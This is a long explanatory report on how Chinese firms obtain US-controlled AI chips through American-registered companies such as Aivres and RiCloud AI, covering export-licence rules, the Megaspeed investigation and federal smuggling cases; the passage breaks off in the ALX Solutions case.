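# How Chinese firms obtain controlled AI chips through US-based companies, and how analysts measure it

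## Why a chip sale inside the United States needs no export licence

The United States limits China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips through export controls, which require companies to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The controls cover processors such as Nvidia's H100 and its later Blackwell models, which data centres install by the thousand to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need a licence under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and pursues companies that ship without one. A controlled chip is an AI processor that needs a licence for export to China, and servers that contain such chips fall under the same controls.

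These controls do not cover a sale between two companies inside the United States. A server dealer in California can sell controlled chips to another Californian company whose sole owner is a firm in Beijing, and neither company needs a licence from BIS. The buyer can then run the servers, rent out their computing power over the internet, or ship them abroad. Different rules apply to each of these steps, and some of those rules changed in November 2026.

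The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the controls aim to keep China from obtaining or making advanced chips, and to curtail the computing and AI applications that such chips make possible. Both aims reflect concern about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. They are about who ends up with the computing power, but the licence requirement usually depends on whether chips physically leave the country. A Chinese-owned firm that keeps its chips in Virginia therefore gets the computing power without exporting them.

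### How the chip rules developed

On 7 October 2022, in the first broad chip rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send chips in the class of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay under the rule's threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), the follow-up rule of October 2023, extended the controls to those versions, partly by setting limits on total processing performance (roughly, how many calculations a chip makes per second, weighted by their precision) and on performance density, which is that figure relative to the chip's size.

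The same rule introduced what exporters call the headquarters rule. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists this as an anti-circumvention measure. Previously, whether a shipment needed a licence depended largely on the destination country, so a Chinese group could order through a subsidiary in a country with no chip restrictions.

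In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Framework for AI Diffusion, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. The Congressional Research Service describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries had presumed approval for vetted data centres and a cap on total computing power. A third group, including China, Russia and North Korea, faced presumed refusal. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but the text stayed in the rulebook until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

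Policy on direct sales to China has since loosened for older chips. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this law on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now judges each application for chips up to roughly the H200's performance on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

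### What counts as an export

Nearly every physical item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Under Part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that phrase means only that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over the item. A licence requirement has to come from another provision, and for controlled chips those provisions apply to three kinds of event.

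An *export* is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a shipment that passes through other countries counts as an export to its final destination, so a crate sent from Los Angeles to Shenzhen through Malaysia is an export to China from the start.

A *reexport* is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. The US claims jurisdiction over these shipments, so a Malaysian company that has never done business in America can still break US law.

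An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end use or end user of an item "within the same foreign country". BIS enforces its rules on these transfers, as a case involving the engineering group Exyte shows. According to a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, BIS alleged that Exyte's Chinese arm helped bring about 13 such transfers between March 2021 and March 2022. Suppliers inside China delivered fairly ordinary goods to a Beijing plant of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which BIS had blacklisted. The deliveries needed a licence even though the goods did not cross a border during them.

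When one California company sells servers to another, nothing leaves the United States, so there is no export. Nothing moves between two foreign countries, so there is no reexport. The servers do get a new end user, but that counts as an in-country transfer only within a foreign country, so the sale needs no licence in California, though it would in Shanghai.

A few provisions treat an event on US soil as an export, but none covers the sale of a server. The best known is the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. "Technology" means the information needed to develop or produce an item, so a chip designer who shows blueprints to a Chinese engineer in Texas may need a licence. The rule does not cover handing over a finished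 server, and a company incorporated in the United States is not a "foreign person" under the EAR, whoever owns it. Another provision covers transfers of encryption software inside the United States to the embassy or affiliate of a foreign country.

Under the clause on spacecraft, a person in the United States who transfers ownership or control of certain spacecraft to a foreign national has made an export, even if the spacecraft does not move. BIS has not written a similar clause for chips.

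The headquarters rule does not cover domestic sales either, although exporters often describe it as worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the rule to "all destinations outside the United States". A Chinese parent company therefore makes no difference while the servers stay in the country, but it is decisive once they leave. The short-lived framework of January 2025 extended the licence requirement to every destination in the world, but it too applied only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The dealer in California could still have sold to the neighbour with the owner in Beijing without a licence.

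### What still binds the seller

A domestic seller needs no export licence, but it still has duties under the EAR. The main one is General Prohibition Ten, in Part 736, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, forward or otherwise service an item with knowledge that a violation of the EAR has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. A dealer that sells servers in California, knowing that the buyer will fly them to China without the required licence, commits its own offence by making the sale.

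Much then depends on the meaning of "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than everyday speech does. The term includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate effort not to learn them, so a sales manager cannot avoid liability by telling staff to stop asking where the servers are going.

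In practice BIS works through "red flags", published warning signs that a seller must resolve before it goes ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies in the trade, collects those that matter for AI chips:

- The customer has no history in the business, or no facility with the power and cooling that the hardware would need.
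- The money comes from a company that appears nowhere else in the paperwork.
- A freight forwarder, whose job is to move goods for others, appears as the final user.
- The customer came into being shortly after a new control took effect.

A seller that sees such a sign must ask questions and get a credible answer. Otherwise, it must drop the sale or raise the matter with BIS.

A domestic seller's duty is weaker than an exporter's. A company that ships controlled chips abroad without a required licence has broken the rules whether or not it understood them. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), a commentary on BIS's rule about subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, calls this strict liability and says ignorance may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. A seller inside the United States that exports nothing is liable only if it knew, in the broad sense, about someone else's violation.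 The Congressional Research Service lists this knowledge standard among the gaps in the controls because it limits firms' responsibility for what finally happens to their products.

If the Californian buyer has a real data centre, pays from its own account, and explains that it will run the servers there, the seller has no open questions to resolve. Chinese ownership alone does not suggest a future violation, since the buyer can lawfully do what it has described. If the buyer changes its mind a year later and ships the servers to China, the buyer commits the violation, and no provision of the EAR obliges the seller to go back and check.

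### Why a blacklisted parent does not blacklist its American subsidiary

BIS restricts exports by recipient as well as by type of good. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods, including many that would not otherwise require one, and BIS usually denies the application. Many large Chinese technology firms, including Huawei, are on the list.

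Until September 2025, BIS restrictions applied only to the companies named on the list. A listed firm's subsidiaries, parents and sister companies were separate legal persons and did not share its restrictions. The law firm Kelley Drye's *White House Issues 1-Year Suspension for BIS 50% Rule Beginning November 10th* (2025) calls this a "legally distinct" standard. BIS often added subsidiaries by name, but exporters could deal with a subsidiary until it was listed. The standard let corporate groups escape restrictions by reorganising. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium linked to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, and according to the Congressional Research Service the company resumed buying technology from American suppliers.

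BIS tried to end this with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 30 September 2025. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed firm to any foreign company in which listed firms together hold 50% or more. Holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed firms are enough, and the rule also applies down a chain of subsidiaries. The US government suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China, and BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports.

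The truce matters little to a subsidiary in California, because the Affiliates Rule would not apply to it even in full force. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) states that the rule covers only foreign entities, not American ones, even if a listed firm owns half or more of them. Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions screening, explains that the rule applies to exports, and a delivery to a US company is not an export. A Californian company wholly owned by a listed Chinese firm can therefore buy controlled chips from an American distributor on the same terms as any other customer.

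A subsidiary is not always treated separately from its listed owner. Kharon quotes BIS's warning that a transaction probably breaks the rules if a subsidiary "acts as an agent, a front, or a shell company" to obtain for a listed firm what that firm could not obtain itself. The warning covers a shell company that forwards chips to its listed owner, but not a genuine American business with a listed owner. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two, and a seller rarely knows enough about the buyer's affairs to tell whether the sale is allowed.

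### One purchase, five outcomes

Suppose a Chinese group sets up a company in Texas, which buys 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, from an American distributor. If the company makes no false statements and neither it nor its parent is on the Entity List, the purchase needs no licence. Whether a licence is needed later depends on what the company does with the servers and, in one case, on the date.

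| What the company does with the servers | Licence needed in mid-2025? | Licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs them in the United States for itself | No | No |
| Keeps them in the United States and rents them to a client in China | No | No |
| Ships them to an unrelated Malaysian buyer | No, in practice | Yes |
| Ships them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Yes | Yes |
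| Ships them to China | Yes, with refusal presumed | Yes, with case-by-case review |

A US company with a Chinese parent exports nothing by owning servers in the United States and running them for itself, so the headquarters rule does not apply. The company may use the servers to train a model for its own products, and its parent may benefit commercially. Sending certain kinds of technology or software to the parent, however, could be an export.

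When a Chinese client rents the chips, it can log in from Shanghai and the hardware never moves. BIS long advised cloud companies that the provider of such a service is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The framework of January 2025 would have added a control on exporting the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it and has now deleted it.

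The November 2026 rule restricts chip rentals by Chinese companies only when the data centre is outside the United States. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, quotes the rule as covering shipments to "overseas data centers". The same rental from a data centre in Texas still needs no licence. However, both before and after the rule, separate provisions of the EAR forbid US persons to give any form of support to certain military ends, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

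If the Texan company ships the chips to an unrelated Malaysian buyer, that is an export and the Texan company is the exporter. Its Chinese ownership does not trigger the headquarters rule, which concerns the company the chips are for. In mid-2025 the only provision that required a licence for an ordinary Malaysian customer was the worldwide framework, which BIS had just announced it would not enforce. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required a licence for Malaysia and several other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, which would not cover this buyer.

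The headquarters rule has required a licence to ship controlled AI chips to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary since November 2023. Some exporters began to doubt this in 2025, because BIS had moved the requirement into the same section as the worldwide framework and then stopped enforcing the framework. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the older requirement had applied throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concludes that an exporter cannot rely on the recipient's physical location alone. By December 2026 the new requirement for Malaysia also applies.

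Shipping the chips to China has needed a licence since October 2022. In mid-2025 BIS would almost certainly have refused one for H200s. In December 2026 an application has a chance, although the Texan company would struggle to make one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an applicant must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The applicant must also certify that the total processing performance sent to China stays below half of what American customers have received. A company with 100 servers does not have those figures, although Nvidia does. If the chips were Blackwells instead of H200s, BIS would still presume refusal.

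### Lawful circumvention and smuggling

The Texan company shows why "circumvention", "diversion" and "smuggling" need to be distinguished, though writers on chip controls often use them interchangeably. *Circumvention* is obtaining controlled chips, or their computing power, against the purpose of the controls, whether or not anyone breaks the law. *Smuggling* is circumvention that breaks the law, by exporting without a required licence or lying about where the goods are going.

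A Chinese group that trains its models on servers in Texas circumvents the controls without smuggling or breaking the export rules, and so does a Chinese client who rents those servers. If the Texan company sends the servers to its parent in Shenzhen without a licence, it is smuggling, and so is anyone who knowingly helps. In mid-2025, the Malaysian sale was lawful if the buyer was what it appeared to be. If the Texan company knew that the buyer would pass the servers on to China, it was exporting to China through Malaysia.

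The first step of a smuggling scheme can look like a lawful purchase, because a distributor's invoice for a sale to a straw purchaser would be much the same as its invoice for an honest sale to a Chinese-owned firm in Texas. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the allegations, the network used straw purchasers and American warehouses to help make it appear that the chips were for customers in the United States or in third countries.

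The boundary is also disputed for computing power rented from data centres outside the United States. The headquarters rule covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. For three years most of the industry took this to mean the company that receives the hardware, so that a Malaysian data centre could lawfully buy chips and rent them to Chinese clients. BIS now maintains that the words covered such rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, is openly sarcastic about that claim. If a court accepted BIS's reading, much of what companies and analysts had counted as lawful circumvention would have been illegal from November 2023. The dispute does not affect servers that stay in the United States, because the rule does not apply without an export.

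## Chinese-owned companies registered in California: Aivres and RiCloud AI

Aivres and RiCloud AI are companies in San Jose, California, with Chinese owners. Nvidia lists both as partners. Aivres builds and sells servers that use Nvidia's chips, while RiCloud AI leases servers to other companies. Neither is on the Entity List. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026, describes how Nvidia came to supply them. It draws on corporate filings and on ownership data that the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington nonprofit that uses public data to uncover smuggling, examined at the reporters' request.

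Both companies can buy controlled chips inside the United States without an export licence. If the chips leave the country, they do so in a later sale or lease. Trade records show that Aivres has exported billions of dollars' worth of servers. There is less public evidence on RiCloud, mainly its ownership, its standing with Nvidia and one large proposed lease.

### From Inspur to Aivres

Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory and is now one of the world's largest makers of computer servers. Shandong province owns most of it. The New York Times used thousands of shipment records, corporate documents and supply contracts to work out how Inspur's network operates. Its September 2026 investigation also ran in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. In March 2023 the Biden administration put Inspur Group on the Entity List, saying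 it had sought American technology to build supercomputers for the Chinese military. Each entry on the list covers a particular name and address. Within days Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road, and soon afterwards its Silicon Valley office changed its sign to Aivres.

The new name did not change the office's legal position, since BIS had not named it in the listing. It probably helped the office pass customer screening, since anyone checking "Inspur" against the list would have found a match. In March 2025 BIS added six more Inspur companies to the list, but not Aivres.

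Inspur's current stake in Aivres is unclear. Asia Times found in company reports that Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit described Aivres Systems as its wholly owned American distributor in August 2023 but did not mention it in the annual report the following April. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake at 33%. Some Chinese commentators say that another state-owned group, China Greatwall, now controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement. CBS News still calls Inspur the parent. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Times that Aivres worked with the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur.

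The size of Inspur's stake has little effect on what Aivres may buy, because the Affiliates Rule does not cover American companies. It matters more in judging whether Aivres buys for its own business or on Inspur's behalf, since US law forbids any company to obtain controlled goods for a blacklisted one. If Aivres sells a server to an unrelated cloud company, it is hard to argue that Aivres bought it for Inspur, even if Inspur shares in the profit. Four officials told the Times that the US government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but the status of that inquiry was unclear. Inspur did not respond to the Times, and Aivres responded to neither the Times nor CBS News.

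### RiCloud AI and its parent in Shenzhen

RiCloud AI is much younger. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen, according to CBS News. Yuxing is legally based in Bermuda, according to its 2023 stock exchange filing *Very Substantial Disposal Relating to Disposal of Land and Property*, and its shares trade in Hong Kong.

Under the headquarters rule, Yuxing counts as Chinese even though it is registered in Bermuda. An American supplier would therefore need a licence to ship controlled chips to a Yuxing subsidiary in Singapore, but not to one in San Jose.

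CBS News also looked at the people who run Yuxing. Cong Yu, its chief executive and co-owner, has a degree in national defence mobilisation from the People's Liberation Army Command College, a Chinese military university. Its chairman, Li Qiang, previously chaired Global Switch, a data centre company that Australia's defence department dropped as a provider in June 2024 over security concerns. These facts might lead a cautious seller to ask more questions, but they are not evidence that RiCloud has diverted any chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

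### What Nvidia's partner status involves

Nvidia sorts its partners into tiers. Aivres is an "elite" partner, the highest rank, and RiCloud is a "preferred" partner, the second highest according to the Argentine news site Infobae. CBS News reports that RiCloud's rank gives it priority access to advanced chips, along with Nvidia's software and technical support. The tiers are a commercial arrangement, and a high rank does not mean that BIS has reviewed the company.

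RiCloud became an Nvidia cloud partner about ten weeks after its incorporation. By 3 December 2025, a press release summarised in TechIntelPro's *GIBO & Ricloud AI Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Cloud* (2025) had described it as an official partner. CBS News asked Nvidia what background checks it had made before granting the status, and Nvidia did not respond.

A ten-week-old company has no history in the business, which is one of BIS's red flags. It may have an experienced parent, though, and Yu also runs a related RiCloud company in California. Without an answer from Nvidia, outsiders cannot tell whether it checked the ownership and was satisfied or did not check.

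Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, answering more general questions about the company's customers, told the Times in September 2026 that Nvidia does not support "diverted products" and sells to well-known partners who help ensure that sales comply with the export rules. The description of a well-known partner fits Aivres, which is part of a long-established server business, better than it fits RiCloud.

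The government abandoned its January 2025 framework for licensing chip exports worldwide. According to PC Gamer, a former assistant commerce secretary in the Biden administration told the Wall Street Journal that the framework would have given officials a chance to examine the customers buying chips as well as the exporters. Without it, the official said, the government was leaving companies "to do their own due diligence".

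### How Nvidia counts the sale

Nvidia's accounts classify chips sold to RiCloud as American sales. Until late 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by the customer's billing location. On that basis, nearly half of its 2024 chip sales went to the United States, 18% to Singapore and 13% to China. In November 2025 it began to sort customers by headquarters instead, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 sales it attributed to China.

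The $7.9 billion does not separate controlled chips from the graphics cards and weaker server chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to Chinese companies, so it does not measure circumvention. It does show how misleading a billing address can be. Under the new method, American customers made up 69% of sales in 2025 and Chinese customers 9%. Those shares still depend on which country Nvidia assigns to companies such as RiCloud, which has an office in San Jose and a parent in Shenzhen. Nvidia warns in its filings that the end customer may not be in the same place as the headquarters, as Outlook India notes in its summary of the investigation.

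### The $5.6 billion that Aivres exported

The Times and ImportGenius, a company that sells trade records, added up Aivres's shipments from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026 and found at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology. More than $3 billion of that was Nvidia equipment, including computers containing Blackwell chips.

Both figures cover goods leaving the United States for Southeast Asia, so neither is an estimate of what entered China. Both give the value of whole systems, including memory, networking and assembly as well as chips. The $3 billion is part of the $5.6 billion, and the rest includes older technology. "At least" means the analysts counted only the shipments they could find.

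In one such shipment, on 27 June 2024, Aivres sent $25.4 million worth of servers containing Nvidia H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The buyer was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to a record of the shipment that the Times published in an earlier investigation.

CBS News reports that the Aivres chips went to Megaspeed and to another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, which served the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance. The article in The Indian Express describes a wider group of buyers, including Megaspeed, made up of data centres and technology firms in Southeast Asia that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and others. It is safer to attribute the full $5.6 billion to this wider group.

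### Megaspeed's origin and ownership

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road split off its Singapore operation, which took the name Megaspeed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that Megaspeed set up Speedmatrix in early 2024, and that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion from June 2024 to June 2025, most of it from Aivres.

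Whether those shipments were legal depends largely on whether Megaspeed was still a Chinese company. If it was, the headquarters rule required a licence for every controlled server that Aivres sent to Speedmatrix, but no licence was needed if Megaspeed was a Singaporean company buying for itself.

Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed was Singaporean. Rizzo said in October 2025 that Nvidia's compliance team had found the company to be "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders. The ownership documents that the Times obtained are limited but consistent with this. They name a shell company as Megaspeed's owner, and the shell belongs to James Tan, a Singaporean who is also Megaspeed's director. When reporters went to the shell's address, they found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan.

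Other evidence suggests links to China. Business records and Tan's social media account indicate that he is in Shanghai. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office said that most of its directors were in China and seldom visited, and that most of its clients were Chinese. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had previously been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. The address on Speedmatrix's shipping records was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it.

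Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags". Nvidia officials said it had raised none. C4ADS (2026) re-examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia's finding about shareholders does not fully settle the matter, because the headquarters rule also depends on where a company is run.

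If the government established that Megaspeed was run from China, Aivres would be the first company at legal risk. As the exporter, it would be strictly liable, while Nvidia, which sold to Aivres inside the United States, would be liable only if it knew of the violation.

### The investigation and the blacklisting

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. That September a BIS official visited its data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Unopened stock worries inspectors because some companies show it to them and later ship it elsewhere. The Times's sources said officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

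The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), released on 17 November, gives the official account of the following year. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges.

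Nvidia's comments in October 2025 look incomplete given this timeline. Rizzo told the Times that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week, found no evidence of diversion and seen a small commercial cloud operating within the rules. Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not say why. By then Megaspeed had been on the "no sell" list for about four months.

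There is also disagreement about how well the list worked. Trade records indicate that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced Nvidia chips by late July 2025. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the company kept buying after Nvidia listed it, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Deliveries of earlier orders might explain a gap of a few weeks. McGuire also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, and the departments have not answered.

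The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, led to his brief resignation. US intelligence officials suspect Alice Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Justice Department has not reached a conclusion, and Beijing denies the allegation. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and had avoided selling to "pass-through shell companies". Nvidia said it had formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

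On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. The news blog Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. The blog cites a Reuters report that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls. It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

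McGuire argues that the listing will do little, and HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), a German news page, explains why. A listing restricts goods that are subject to the EAR, and a chip made abroad and shipped between foreign countries may not be subject to them unless BIS applies the foreign direct product rule, which it did not do for Megaspeed. The objection applies less to the route through San Jose, because Aivres ships from the United States and now needs a licence to send a server to Megaspeed. BIS would presumably refuse the licence.

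### Aolani and ByteDance

Aivres's most explicit link to a Chinese user is through Aolani. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with 72 chips in each and roughly 36,000 in total. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan goes through.

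The Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, described a plan in progress, so the $2.5 billion is not a total of completed deliveries. Under the plan, the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses them remotely.

The sums for Aivres, Megaspeed and Aolani cover different sellers, buyers and periods:

| Amount | Goods | Seller and buyer | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $5.6 billion | Advanced technology, including the Blackwell systems in the next row | Aivres to buyers in Southeast Asia | April 2024 to February 2026 | The Indian Express |
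| More than $3 billion | Computers with Blackwell chips, and other Nvidia equipment | Aivres to buyers in Southeast Asia | April 2024 to February 2026 | The Indian Express |
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted Nvidia technology | Mostly Aivres, to Speedmatrix | June 2024 to June 2025 | The New York Times |
| $4.6 billion | Imports of Nvidia hardware | Megaspeed's suppliers to Megaspeed | 2022 to 2025 | C4ADS |
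| More than $2.5 billion | About 36,000 Blackwell chips in servers | Aivres to Aolani | Plan reported in March 2026 | Reuters |

Adding these amounts together would count many servers twice. Most of Speedmatrix's purchases are also included in Aivres's exports and Megaspeed's imports, and some of Aolani's servers may already be in the Aivres total.

### Servers that went on to China

The Times also reported on servers that entered China, though their connection to Aivres is indirect. A Malaysian electronics manufacturer that does business with Inspur companies in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore and mainland China has been shipping servers to a Chinese firm called Maginfra. Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in one six-month period, and more than 1,500 of them were priced in the range of high-end AI machines.

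The customs entries do not describe the servers or the chips inside them, so the evidence that they are AI hardware is their price. The evidence for Inspur's involvement is circumstantial. Maginfra is a government-owned company down the street from Inspur's headquarters, many of its patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur, and the legal representative of its parent has held posts at companies with Inspur connections. William George, research director at ImportGenius, told the Times that it was hard not to see a state-sponsored network for bypassing the controls. Maginfra and Inspur did not comment. The Trump administration approved a licence in 2026 for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200, so not every advanced chip the company obtains is contraband.

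Accounts of another Aivres sale conflict. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Aivres servers to an Indonesian telecoms company. Asia Times summarises the report as describing a diversion into China, but according to PC Gamer, export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules. Shipping Blackwells to China without a licence would have broken those rules, so the servers more probably stayed in Indonesia while a Chinese client used them remotely.

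### RiCloud's lease to a whisky importer

RiCloud's best-known customer is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company that imported whisky. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease the company 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, for $120 million, or $400,000 a server. CBS News calls this a signed deal. RedState's *The Nvidia Scandal Just Took Another Disturbing Turn* (2026) describes the document as a nonbinding letter of intent. If so, the lease may never take effect and the servers may not have moved.

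Agencia made a profit of $609,000 in 2025, and the lease would cost nearly 200 times that. The company's AI commitments this year total between $488 million and $598 million. It said in February that the move into data centres was part of a wider review of opportunities outside whisky. It did not respond to CBS News.

Li Qiang, the chairman of RiCloud's parent, became chairman of Agencia before the whisky importer made those commitments. The connection explains how Agencia came to RiCloud, but it makes the lease weaker evidence of independent demand. A seller who relied on the lease to show where the servers were going would still have to ask who would use them and who was paying.

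The lease would raise an export question only if the servers left the United States. If RiCloud shipped them to Taiwan, BIS could ask whether the chips were for Agencia or for RiCloud, which would still own them. If they were for RiCloud, the headquarters rule would require a licence.

The same question applies to RiCloud's plans in Southeast Asia. According to the December 2025 press release, RiCloud and GIBO, an AI animation company, plan to build AI data centres together in several countries there. RiCloud would need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre it owned in those countries.

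## Front companies and false destinations: what the US criminal cases show

Federal prosecutors have announced no charges against Aivres or RiCloud, but they have charged people linked to other American companies with sending controlled chips to China without a licence. Five of these cases, which became public between August 2025 and October 2026, describe in detail how smugglers use a US company. In four, the company bought the hardware in the United States and then allegedly exported it under a false destination. The fifth is against people who worked for the American seller.

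Complaints and indictments contain allegations that prosecutors still have to prove. At least two of the defendants have pleaded guilty, which establishes the facts they admitted but doesn't prove the charges against anyone else.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, California. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the company was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip rules. Prosecutors allege that over nearly three years the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, including H100s, without ever applying for a licence.

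ALX both bought and sold chips. It allegedly bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, a large server maker in San Jose, and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors also say that ALX falsely described one of those shipments in December 2024.

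The companies that supposedly received the goods never paid for them. ALX's money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators could see this by comparing the names on the export records with those on the payments. They then searched ALX's office and seized both defendants' phones, which they say contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the controls.

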